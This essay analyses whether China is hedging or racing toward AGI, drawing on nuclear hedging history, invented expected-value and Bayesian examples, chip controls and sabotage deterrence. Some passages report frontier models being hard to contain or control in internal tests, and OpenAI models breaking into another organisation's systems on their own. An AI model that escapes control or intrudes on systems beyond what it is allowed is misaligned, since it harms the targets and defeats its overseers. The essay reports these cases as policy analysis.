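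Participants wanted to know whether the 12-month schedule implied by China's plan was realistic and whether the American company had AGI, as it claimed. They debated what would go wrong if China reached AGI first. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a durable advantage, and what that advantage would be. They also needed to know how much time they had, but their answers depended on how each of them defined AGI.

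These judgements largely determined what people recommended. Those who thought the first mover would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They also considered more seriously measures that would help American AI but might destabilise relations with China. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

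A follower's officials would presumably ask much the same questions about an American breakthrough, with less information to go on. The exercise made the evidence easy to see, because participants received an intelligence report at the start and a company asked for their help in the second turn. They still couldn't agree on what the news meant. Six runs of a role-playing game can't show how long real officials would take, but they suggest that the "believe it" row of the timeline should allow more than a few days. A government could also study the questions about a durable advantage before a crisis. If it had already decided what kind of evidence would convince it, it could spend the crisis checking for that evidence.

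### False alarms and waiting for certainty

The invented example used earlier to compare racing with hedging can also show how sure a government should be before it sprints. A sprint costs 120, and winning a decisive contest instead of losing it is worth 600. If the sprint succeeds with probability q and the government believes with probability p that AI is decisive, sprinting pays when

p × q × 600 > 120, or p > 0.2 / q

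With a q of 0.6, the government should start sprinting once it is more than one-third sure. Most sprints begun at that threshold would turn out to be unnecessary, but they would still be worth it on average. If the chips could later serve ordinary customers, so that a false alarm cost 60 instead of 120, the threshold would fall to 20 percent.

Waiting raises p if the evidence suggests AI will be decisive, but it also lowers q. At a q of 0.3, the government needs to be two-thirds sure, and at 0.2 a sprint isn't worth starting even if the government is certain. Suppose it is 40 percent sure today, with a q of 0.6. Sprinting now would gain 24 on average. If it instead waited until it knew whether AI was decisive, it would save the 120 whenever the answer was no. If q had fallen to 0.3 by then, waiting would also gain 24 on average. So in this example, waiting for certainty is better only if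 q falls by less than half.

The example leaves out some harms of a false alarm. Merging laboratories would disrupt the competition that keeps China near the frontier, and restoring it might take years. A visible sprint could also frighten Washington into speeding up. Officials who had raised one false alarm would struggle to get anyone to listen to the next. These harms favour sprinting in stages, starting with steps that are quiet and easy to reverse, such as filling one large site with similar chips or having laboratories practise a joint training run. A government could take those steps at 20 percent confidence and leave mergers and requisitions until later.

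Waiting for certainty can be dangerous as well as expensive. In Qian's article, the policy analyst Dean Ball warns that if China came to believe in AGI late, it would have to pay more to catch up, and that "dangerous outcomes are very possible". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, and expects the answers that matter most to arrive too late. The essay is about AI's dangers, not races between states, but if it is right, a government that waited to learn what AGI could do might find out too late for anyone to act.

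### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

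If the leaders keep their best models internal, a follower can see much less of the frontier. It can't test those models, train its own on their outputs, or learn from what millions of users discover. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is seven months behind the released models, and the leaders hold their new ones back for six months. The laboratory is then 13 months behind the real frontier, but its measured lag is still seven months. The measured gap could even shrink while the true gap grew, which would falsely reassure the follower.

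An internal model can also speed up the leader's own research without ever reaching a customer. The "see the evidence" step therefore takes longest when the follower has the least time to spare. The follower might have to rely on spies or on indirect signs, such as a company using more of its chips for its own research and selling less of their output.

However, secrets of this kind leak. News of the stronger models came out because worried employees talked to a reporter, and a week later *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column, discussed their concerns. American arguments over safety have become a useful source of warning for anyone trying to follow the frontier. They reveal roughly how powerful the hidden models are but not how to build them. A follower could therefore learn in time that it needed to sprint, but still find the sprint harder because it had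 nothing to copy.

### What China did with the evidence of 2026

By the end of 2026 a government looking for triggers had plenty to consider. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A computer had checked the proof, which left little room to doubt the ability behind it. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that more proofs soon followed, some from Google. OpenAI's models had broken into another organisation's systems on their own. Anthropic had reported a steep rise in the research its AI did with little supervision, and then warned investors of a dramatic acceleration.

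Public news of this kind reaches China within days. On 8 September Axios reported that three Anthropic researchers feared uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) includes a translation showing that *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, had the story by the 10th. The state also has specialists who follow the frontier. In May Yu Xiaohui, the head of a government research institute, wrote in the Party journal *Qiushi* about how to understand the frontier of AI and the competition over it, and mentioned that Xi had chaired two Politburo study sessions on the subject. Company researchers have even closer knowledge. Yao Shunyu, who spoke at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January, had left OpenAI and was working for Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). This evidence doesn't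 show that Beijing can see unreleased American models.

Beliefs have changed much more slowly. In June *Red Flag Manuscript*, a theory magazine carried on *Qiushi*'s website, published an essay by Yang Jianlei calling AI a tool with no consciousness or values of its own. Yang warned that treating it as something more mysterious could lead to strategic misjudgement. Yang acknowledges that China's habit of "follower-style innovation" has left the country good at improving other people's designs and weaker at inventing new ones. But Yang proposes finding a path that depends less on adding ever more chips and electricity, and making more use of China's factories and energy. A reader who agreed with Yang would probably see the American breakthroughs as impressive engineering and carry on as before.

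*AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that when American fears of AI surged in September, China dismissed them as "fearmongering". A commentary in Beijing Youth Daily argued that Westerners are afraid because they expect a few rich companies to use AI for themselves and don't trust their governments to stop them, while Chinese people trust the state to correct anything that threatens society. On this view, Beijing can learn something about American capitalism from the alarm in San Francisco, but little about how close AGI is.

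The article in *Qiushi* on 16 November, by contrast, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean something closer to a "burst" of intelligence, and some may regard the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The article appeared three days before Xi and Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen, so the editors may have had foreign readers in mind too.

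Even so, the article is a real change from June. A government that thinks AI is only a tool has no reason to fear a rival's explosion, so accepting that such an explosion is possible is a large part of the "believe it" step. The article presents the explosion as a danger to everyone and doesn't call for slowing down or speeding up, so officials who took it seriously might decide to sprint, but they could just as reasonably seek an agreement with Washington.

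Chinese laboratory leaders are more direct. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026), who consulted a dozen specialists in September 2026, notes that several AI experts had long insisted that neither China's government nor its laboratories took AGI seriously. That claim now looks out of date for the laboratories. But if they expect AI to stop at about human level, they may still advise the government that reaching AGI a few months late would be tolerable.

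Official responses to each event have mostly called for rules and wider use of AI. In his July speech in Shanghai, according to a Xinhua commentary, Xi called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response to keep AI under control. Leaders could in principle also use such a system to detect a rival pulling ahead, but its stated purpose is to prevent accidents and misuse. After the OpenAI break-in, People's Daily called for safety standards and praised open-source models, noting that engineers had used China's GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack when the safeguards on closed models got in the way. People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026), published on 26 November, the same month as the Riemann proof, still celebrated smart cars, robotic arms and driverless mining trucks. Thorbecke, however, thinks China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

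The most urgent language came from the army. In PLA Daily on 25 November, Zhang Xicheng compared preparing for AI-driven warfare to a quiz question that goes to whoever answers first, and warned that anyone half a beat slow would find it very hard to overtake later. This is close to the critics' case against a late sprint, but Zhang was writing about drones, sensors, data links and commanders who use new equipment in old ways. Zhang proposed realistic training and more people who understand both algorithms and tactics, with no mention of AGI or larger models.

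None of this amounts to starting a sprint. No one has reported an order to pool chips, a merger of laboratories or a programme on the scale that RAND imagined. But the lack of a visible decision by early December is fairly weak evidence about what comes next. If believing the evidence and making a decision take seven months, as they did after R1, the events of August to November 2026 would lead to a decision between March and June 2027. Qian argues that outsiders read too much into terms like AGI in Chinese documents and speeches, and should track capabilities instead. By that standard, a sudden change in what DeepSeek's and Huawei's data centres were doing would be stronger evidence of a sprint than another article in *Qiushi*.

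## What nuclear hedging shows about unused capability

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of states that could build a powerful technology but held back. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) counts about thirty states that explored getting nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most stopped short or turned back, but some kept the means to build a bomb later. How rivals treated those states is the best available evidence of how rivals might treat a country that could sprint toward AGI but hasn't.

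In 2002 Levite, then a visiting fellow at Stanford, described nuclear hedging as a strategy between pursuing nuclear weapons and giving up a weapons programme. A hedger keeps, or at least appears to keep, a workable option to make nuclear weapons with its own technology within a few weeks to a few years. The definition includes appearances because rivals react to what they believe a state can do.

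Levite and Dalton now divide that range more finely. They call a state a hedger if it deliberately created the option and is more than six months from a weapon, and a "threshold" state if it could build at least one device within about three to six months of deciding to. They reserve "latency" for a capability that grew out of peaceful nuclear work without any plan for a weapon. Other scholars use the term more broadly, for any ability to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly without having built them, whatever the intention. The broad sense is more useful when the intention is in doubt, as it is with China and AI, though the narrow one would describe an option to sprint that Chinese companies created by accident.

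### What makes a hedger move

The political scientist Vipin Narang sorts hedgers by what keeps them from building nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, presents his scheme as a series of questions, starting with whether the state faces an acute security threat. If it doesn't, Narang expects technical hedging, in which the state develops useful technology but leaves open whether to build weapons.

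If the state does face such a threat, its strategy then depends on whether a great power has formally promised to protect it. A state with that promise becomes an insurance hedger, shortening the time it would need to build a bomb in case its protector abandons it. A state without a protector has to rely on itself. If its politicians don't agree on building a weapon, it adopts what Narang calls hard hedging, standing ready to build while it waits for a consensus at home.

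Once a threatened, unprotected state has that consensus, it stops hedging. It can sprint openly only if it is too strong for others to stop, as the United States and the Soviet Union were. A weaker state must either find a major power to shelter it, as the United States sheltered Pakistan after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, or hide its programme. Narang expects most future nuclear programmes to be hidden.

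A nuclear hedger moves to build a bomb when the threat gets worse, its protector becomes unreliable or its politicians agree. It doesn't need to learn anything new about the weapon, because everyone has known since 1945 what a nuclear bomb does. An AI hedger is also waiting to find out whether the technology is decisive, which makes its trigger harder to recognise.

If China is hedging in AI, it looks most like a hard hedger. It has a powerful rival and no protector, and its leaders show no sign of agreeing that AGI is worth a race. On Narang's logic, a political shock, such as a crisis over Taiwan, might lead them to agree as easily as a technical one. But Shaw points out that the theory is limited because Narang studied only states that had seriously considered nuclear weapons, and it isn't clear that Beijing has ever seriously considered a sprint.

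### Three ways an unbuilt weapon can deter

A state may also benefit from its option to build nuclear weapons without exercising it. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024) describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons can use its ability to build them to deter a rival.

In deterrence by proliferation, a state threatens to build a bomb if a rival does something it dislikes. The punishment is that the rival would have to live with another nuclear power. In 1961 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, declared that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. The threat didn't work. Israel probably had its first bomb by 1967, and Egypt never carried out the threat.

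In deterrence by delayed attack, the state would build a bomb after a war began and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan. American military intelligence judged in 1999 that Japan could have a crude device within a year. China or North Korea would have to consider that a long war with Japan might turn nuclear.

Deterrence by doubt relies on the rival suspecting that a bomb already exists. Before the ground war against Iraq in 1991, the coalition's commander, Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Saddam Hussein might have one, but the coalition attacked anyway and had freed Kuwait by the end of February. Iraq was a hedger that had spent much of the previous decade building up its nuclear industry, and it sprinted late. Saddam started a crash programme in August 1990, just after invading Kuwait, and hoped for a first weapon by April 1991, but the war it was meant for ended before then.

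Fuhrmann sees three obstacles to these forms of deterrence. The first is delay, which mostly affects deterrence by proliferation and by delayed attack. A rival may not think far enough ahead to notice the threat, or may expect to stop the bomb before it is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union took little more than a month to conquer Poland in 1939, and no state without nuclear weapons could build a bomb that quickly today. A leader may also care less about a punishment that will fall on a successor.

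The second obstacle is that carrying out the threat could hurt the state that made it. A country that builds a bomb risks sanctions and the loss of its allies, and it can make this move only once. Threats that rely on delayed attack or doubt are even harder to believe, because the state would have to use a nuclear weapon, not just own one.

The third is that latency can provoke the attack it is meant to deter. Fuhrmann and the political scientist Sarah Kreps found 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered striking another country's nuclear plants. The danger is greatest with deterrence by doubt, since a state that hints at having a bomb gives its enemies a reason to act. Two latent rivals may also race to build a weapon because each fears the other will do so first.

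Fuhrmann thinks a state can reduce these problems by running plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, making threats only when its vital interests are at stake, and showing restraint. Plants shorten the delay and make other governments pay attention. In the early 1980s, Argentina and Belgium were about equally far from a bomb. Argentina was working on enrichment and worried its neighbours, whereas Belgium had closed its plutonium plant in 1974, and nobody seems to have thought much about a Belgian bomb. Fuhrmann expects the benefits of latency to be small and unreliable even with all three remedies.

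### Making the threat and the promise believable

A threat to build a weapon deters only if it comes with a believable promise not to build one otherwise. A rival that expects the weapon in any case gains nothing by holding back. The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that the need for a believable threat conflicts with the need for a believable promise. A state with little technology can't make its threat believable. If a state can already produce the material and turn it into a weapon, others regard the bomb as inevitable and no longer believe the promise.

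Some invented numbers show why this favours the middle. Let *a* be the chance, in the rival's eyes, that the state will build the weapon if provoked, and *b* the chance that it will build it anyway. If a new nuclear power would cost the rival *C* and provoking the state would gain it *G*, the threat works when

(*a* − *b*) × *C* > *G*

With *C* at 100, the calculation might look like this at different stages of a programme.

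| Stage of the programme | *a* | *b* | Expected cost of provoking the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| Middle | 70% | 20% | 50 |
| Nearly complete | 90% | 70% | 20 |

A rival that stood to gain 30 would hold back only in the middle case. The nearly complete programme is the most dangerous of the three, but it deters barely more than the early one because most of its danger exists regardless of what the rival does.

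Fuhrmann accepts that the problem exists but thinks an advanced state can still keep *b* low by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, admitting inspectors, and avoiding work needed only for a weapon, such as preparing a test site. Japan's history supports Fuhrmann on this point, and Iran's supports Volpe.

### Japan and Iran

Japan has been able to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel since the 1970s. By its government's count, it owned about 44.5 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2023, with about 8.6 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, estimates that a first weapon takes 8 kilograms, so the stock in Japan would be enough for more than 1,000. Plutonium from power reactors is less convenient for bombs than plutonium made for the purpose, but the IAEA uses the same figure for both.

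No country has attacked Japan over its ability to build nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton think it could probably develop them within months, although they see little public evidence of a plan to do so. Narang classes Japan as an insurance hedger. A Japanese defence minister, Satoshi Morimoto, has called the civilian nuclear programme a "latent deterrent", and Narang finds that Japanese politicians hint at going nuclear whenever the region becomes less stable. The United States then repeats its promise to protect Japan, so the threat works mainly on an ally. Japan's own promise not to acquire nuclear weapons has recently become a little less firm, because its government began reviewing its long-standing non-nuclear principles in 2025, which led to protests at home.

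Iran had far less material but was moving toward a weapon. It took 21 years to get from its first centrifuge work to a large enrichment plant. A 2015 agreement limited the programme until the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran later began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that weapons designers prefer. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms at that level, according to an IAEA estimate cited in RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). That contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. At the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms per weapon, it was enough for about ten weapons if enriched further.

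Iranian officials publicised how close they were to being able to build a nuclear weapon. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of the country's atomic energy organisation, compared the programme to a car whose engine and gearbox Iran had already made. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign that began on 13 June 2025. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before, and inspectors had been due to visit it on 13 June (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026).

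The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants but didn't end the problem. By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025), but Iran has kept them out of the bombed ones. A second, wider war began on 28 February 2026. The two sides signed a memorandum in Islamabad and started detailed nuclear talks in Switzerland that June, according to RT's *Trump's Iran gamble now enters its hardest phase*. By November the heavy fighting had mostly stopped, but there was still no settlement.

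The IAEA reported on 1 September 2026 that it couldn't establish the size, composition or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). It also doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in November that not one atom of the enriched material would leave the country. Ten days later the foreign minister offered to negotiate over the stockpile if it stayed in Iran (El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026)), a condition that conflicts with Washington's demands.

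### Why one was attacked and the other was not

| | Japan | Iran before June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance | American protection | No great-power guarantee |
| Inspection | IAEA inspectors throughout | IAEA inspectors at declared sites, with disputes over access |
| Declared intent | No nuclear weapons | No nuclear weapons, but a right to enrich |
| Distance from a first device | Months, or up to two years on cautious estimates | About three to six months |

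How close a country is to a nuclear weapon explains less than one might expect about whether it is attacked. Japan may have been nearly as close as Iran and had enough plutonium for a far larger arsenal, but it was not attacked. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when both countries were much further from a bomb than Iran was in 2025. Governments that want to destroy a programme often prefer to strike before a reactor is running, because bombing it after that would spread radioactive material.

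Declarations explain even less, since Japan and Iran both said they didn't want nuclear weapons. Their conduct differed more. Japan can at least say that its plutonium is for reactor fuel, but Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and it had no plausible civilian use for that uranium.

Inspection didn't protect Iran either. Levite and Dalton note that a threshold state can use inspectors to document its progress, because they check declared material without judging what it is for. The IAEA could confirm how much uranium Iran had, so Iran's enemies could tell how close it was to a bomb. Inspection makes a promise more believable when it covers the activity people fear, but the IAEA has no routine mandate to look for work on warheads or missiles.

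Japan's alliance with the United States probably matters most. The United States is the country best able to destroy a nuclear programme, and it protects Japan. That protection also gives Japan less reason to build a bomb and something to lose if it does. Washington used the same leverage on South Korea, another ally, in the 1970s, when it threatened the whole security relationship over a plutonium plant that Seoul wanted to buy from France. But an American nuclear guarantee isn't essential. Brazil has none like Japan's, and nobody has bombed its nine sensitive nuclear fuel facilities. Iran, unlike Brazil, had enemies that were both able and willing to strike.

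Two cases can't settle how much each factor contributes, especially since the factors all point the same way. Iran is evidence against Fuhrmann's argument that scattered and buried plants make a preventive strike less attractive. It had at least five known sites, one under a mountain, and its enemies attacked anyway. Fuhrmann's related point that knowledge survives bombing has held up better, and Iran's uranium may have survived too.

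### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

The largest difference between nuclear and AI hedging is that a nuclear weapon is still useful when it comes late. North Korea first tested one in 2006, 61 years after the United States, and has been much safer from invasion since. A few bombs are enough to make an attack very dangerous, even for an enemy with thousands. A nuclear hedger can therefore wait for decades, as Japan has, and lose little if no war comes. If AI gives the leader a decisive advantage, a follower that reaches AGI later may gain almost nothing, so the success of long nuclear hedges is poor evidence that a long AI hedge would succeed. If it doesn't, a late AGI might be as useful as a late bomb, but the hedger would also have less need to sprint.

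AI also has no agreed threshold. The IAEA's 8-kilogram yardstick stays fixed, but the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability falls each year, perhaps by as much as two-thirds. An inspector using a fixed computing limit would soon miss models as capable as the ones the limit was meant to catch. Nobody knows how much computing power decisive AI would take, either.

Nuclear thresholds are less exact than they look when stated in kilograms, so the contrast with AI is a matter of degree. Besides fissile material, a weapon needs a warhead design, a missile or aircraft to carry it, trained forces and a policy for using it. Experts who agree on how much plutonium Japan has still give estimates from under six months to two years for how long it would need to build a bomb. For AI, experts would also disagree about the equivalent of the plutonium stockpile.

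The inputs to AI are also in daily commercial use. This makes an AI hedge much cheaper than a nuclear one, and a state needs no cover story for a data centre that serves millions of customers. But it also means that AI has no equivalent of enriching uranium to 60 percent, a step with so little civilian purpose that it reveals what a state wants. Fuhrmann argues that enrichment plants make a threat believable partly because they are expensive and bring political trouble, so a state that wasn't serious wouldn't build them. Chips that pay for themselves don't show seriousness in this way, so a rival can't tell from them whether a state is preparing to sprint.

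Doubt fits AI best of Fuhrmann's three mechanisms. A laboratory can keep a powerful model on its own servers, and no inspector has a right to examine it. Fear of what the model could do might lead a rival to hold back or to speed up its own work. Deterrence by proliferation fits badly when companies are already pursuing AGI as fast as they can, because a threat to start racing does little to deter a rival that thinks the race has already begun. In the formula, *b* is already close to *a*. Delayed attack would work only if a late AGI could still do serious harm to a state that already had one.

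The means of prevention differ too. A large data centre is easier to find than a buried enrichment plant and spreads no radiation if someone bombs it. But bombing one in China would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state, so other states are more likely to cut off its chips. Narang's theory suggests that a state others can't stop sprints openly, while one they can stop tends to hide its sprint. China is strong enough to resist military pressure but still depends partly on foreign chips and memory, so it would have good reason to conceal the beginning of a sprint until it had secured its supplies.

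### Lessons that still apply

Unused nuclear and AI capabilities both need upkeep. Levite and Dalton observe that a stock of uranium or plutonium keeps fairly well, but facilities, knowledge and staff decline unless a state spends money on them. AI has no equivalent of that stock because chips and training methods both go out of date, so an AI hedger can't store its most important ingredient the way Japan stores plutonium.

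Volpe's problem applies to AI almost unchanged. Preparations that make a late sprint more likely to succeed, such as filling one large site with similar chips or rehearsing a joint training run, also make a promise of restraint harder to believe. A nuclear hedger can offset this by accepting inspections, but AI has no equivalent inspectorate, so an AI hedger would have to let rivals see how it uses its largest data centres before they had agreed on what to look for.

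Iran's case also shows the risk to a rival of attacking a hedger's capability. Before June 2025, inspectors could say almost to the kilogram how much highly enriched uranium Iran had. The strikes set its programme back, but the United States and Israel no longer know where that uranium is, and Iranian leaders can see that North Korea, which did build a bomb, has not been attacked in the same way. Similarly, a rival that tries to cripple a hedger's AI might slow the hedger down, but it would also give the hedger's laboratories a reason to stop publishing, and their publications are one of the few ways outsiders can tell how close they are to the frontier.

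## How the United States and China read each other's capacity to sprint

No international agency counts AI chips the way the IAEA counts uranium, so the United States and China have to judge each other's intentions from satellite images, company announcements and spies. Most of what they see is equipment, which is ambiguous evidence of intent because a state secretly racing toward AGI and a hedged follower that only wants to keep its option to sprint both need large data centres.

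Suppose American analysts think it 30 percent likely that China is secretly racing and 70 percent likely that it is hedging. They then see a large new data centre. They would have expected one with 90 percent probability from a racer and 60 percent from a hedger. Bayes' rule gives their new estimate that China is racing:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39

The data centre raises the estimate by only nine points, because a hedger would probably have built one too. Analysts would learn even less from a second data centre like it, since they already know that China is building them.

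### Which observations would tell more

An observation is informative if one kind of state would produce it much more often than the other. The probabilities below are invented, and each row starts again from 30 percent.

| Observation | Chance if racing | Chance if hedging | New estimate of a secret race |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large new data centre | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Top laboratories stop publishing their models' weights | 60% | 20% | 56% |
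| A very large site has no visible customers | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| Senior researchers from rival companies move to one site | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| Top laboratories keep publishing strong models | 40% | 80% | 18% |

The movement of researchers is the strongest sign that a country is racing, because it hurts the companies they leave and a hedger has no reason to accept that harm before its trigger for sprinting is met. But such a move is easy to hide, so if analysts looked for one and found nothing, their estimate of the probability that the country is racing should fall only to about 21 percent. As with nuclear hedging, better preparation also makes a hedger look more like a racer.

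### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

How much a secret race would matter depends on what AI turns out to be. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, offers a way to plan despite that uncertainty. Jake Sullivan was the American national security adviser until January 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government.

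One framework is based on three questions: whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or be "bounded and jagged" (impressive but uneven and eventually limited), whether catching up with a breakthrough is easy or hard, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds, which call for different policies.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Chip controls | American spending |
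|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | As tight as Washington can enforce | Perhaps a new Manhattan Project |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect computing power, weights and staff | High, but no national mobilisation |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Useless if China has good chips of its own, otherwise a way to buy time | High, with new defences |
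| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | No specific advice | Weaker case for a big push, more for robotics and exports |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Useful, if they don't hinder American sales abroad | Steady research and industrial policy |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Keep critical elements at home | Safety and wide use |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Little benefit, possibly harmful | Match China's pace and finance exports |
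| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | No specific advice | Whatever expected revenue justifies |

A hedged follower falls somewhere between racing and staying out of the race. Sullivan and Feldman allow for this middle position, saying that a partial Chinese investment in frontier AI would raise the odds that Beijing follows closely or even closes the gap unexpectedly. But in their World Two scenario, they expect the United States to be the sole leader even if China makes that investment, because catching up is so hard.

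They also warn that the lead in World Two might not last, because China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. A government could perhaps decide that overnight, but gathering chips and training a model would take months even on an optimistic timeline. China would probably be too late in World Two, but in World Four, where catching up is easy, it could quickly wipe out the American lead. So if Washington believes China is hedging, it should worry less about whether China is racing today than about how hard American advances are to copy.

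The flip also means that the answers to the three questions aren't independent. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of superintelligence, a 50 percent chance that catching up is hard, and a 30 percent chance that China is racing. If these were independent, World One would have a probability of 7.5 percent, and the new data centre would raise it to about 10 percent. But if an American breakthrough would certainly make China race, World Two would turn into World One as soon as superintelligence arrived, and their combined probability is 25 percent. In this example, China's response to a breakthrough matters much more than what the data centre reveals about its current plans.

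### What each reading implies for chip controls

If China is already racing toward AGI with too few chips, export controls slow it directly. If it only wants AI in its factories and hospitals, controls make that more expensive and do little for US security. If it is hedging, the controls also affect when it would choose to sprint.

The earlier invented example comparing racing with hedging shows how controls could backfire. With even odds that AI is decisive, timely warning, and a 60 percent chance that a late sprint works, hedging is worth 30 to the follower and racing now is worth −20. Suppose China came to expect that Washington would cut off its remaining chip supplies as soon as a sprint began, lowering the sprint's chance of success to 40 percent. Winning a decisive contest instead of losing it is worth 600, so at even odds that AI is decisive, the 20-point drop reduces the value of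 hedging by 60, to −30. Racing at once would then be the better choice.

This applies to controls that China expects to tighten later. Controls already in force also make an early race harder to win, so they don't necessarily push a hedger into starting one. A government that wants its rival to keep waiting should therefore avoid making waiting look riskier than racing, which is difficult when it tightens its rules every few months.

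American preparations could alarm Beijing in the same way. Sullivan and Feldman want Washington to have a plan ready to execute for each of the eight worlds, and to prepare for the most dangerous ones even if it thinks them unlikely. The plan for World One might include a Manhattan Project. That is sensible hedging, but Chinese intelligence officers who learned of the plan would have to judge whether it was a contingency plan or the first stage of a race.

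### How sure a rival should be before it responds

Washington could respond to China's unused capacity by denying it chips, by threatening to sabotage a sprint, or by making the United States better able to survive one. Responding to a racer brings some gain, and responding to a state that was only hedging brings some loss. If p is the chance that China is racing, a response is worthwhile when

p × gain > (1 − p) × loss

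Some invented values show how much the required certainty can vary.

| Response | Gain if China is racing | Loss if it is hedging | Worthwhile when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build resilience | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Deny chips | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Sabotage | 50 | 100 | 67% |

At 39 percent, only resilience meets its threshold. Justifying sabotage would take three more observations as informative as the data centre, all independent of it and of each other. The values are debatable, but sabotage would still require the most certainty because a mistake could start both a war and a race.

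### Denying chips

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic argues similarly in its scenarios for 2028 that the democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their lead in computing power. The advantage of denying China this hardware is that it limits China's capacity to sprint even when no one knows whether Beijing intends to.

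Anthropic also sells models that compete with Chinese ones, as Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in *Global Times*. That doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong, and the evidence on China's chip shortage mostly supports it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the argument's premise. It traces the controls partly to the belief that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins, and says this zero-sum view has serious consequences for the rest of the world.

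Another objection to denying China chips is that it uses up leverage. If the United States already withholds every chip, it can't threaten to withhold more when a sprint begins, and China has had years to develop its own supply. Controls also push Chinese buyers to smuggle chips or rent them abroad, so the United States knows less about how much computing power China has.

### Threatening sabotage

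Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argued for deterrence by sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for sole control of superintelligence would disrupt the project, first by spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, perhaps by physically attacking data centres. If each side expects this, neither gains by making the bid. The three think the great powers are already more or less in this position and want them to make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on how such attacks would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

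A credible sabotage threat could replace part of a hedged follower's sprint capacity. If China could reliably interrupt American training runs, it would have less need to catch up with them. The biggest American sites are also more attractive targets because they are much larger than any known site in China.

But the threat depends on recognising a bid for dominance in time, and an American analyst who puts the probability of a sprint at 39 percent still thinks a hedger is more likely. There may also be little time to act. A run of 10²⁶ operations, larger than most of the runs behind Anthropic's 2026 models, would take about 48 days at Horinger. A saboteur would have to notice the run, persuade a president that it was the dangerous one and attack before it finished. If the sprint consisted mainly of AI agents doing research on chips scattered around the country, there might be no single run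 to attack.

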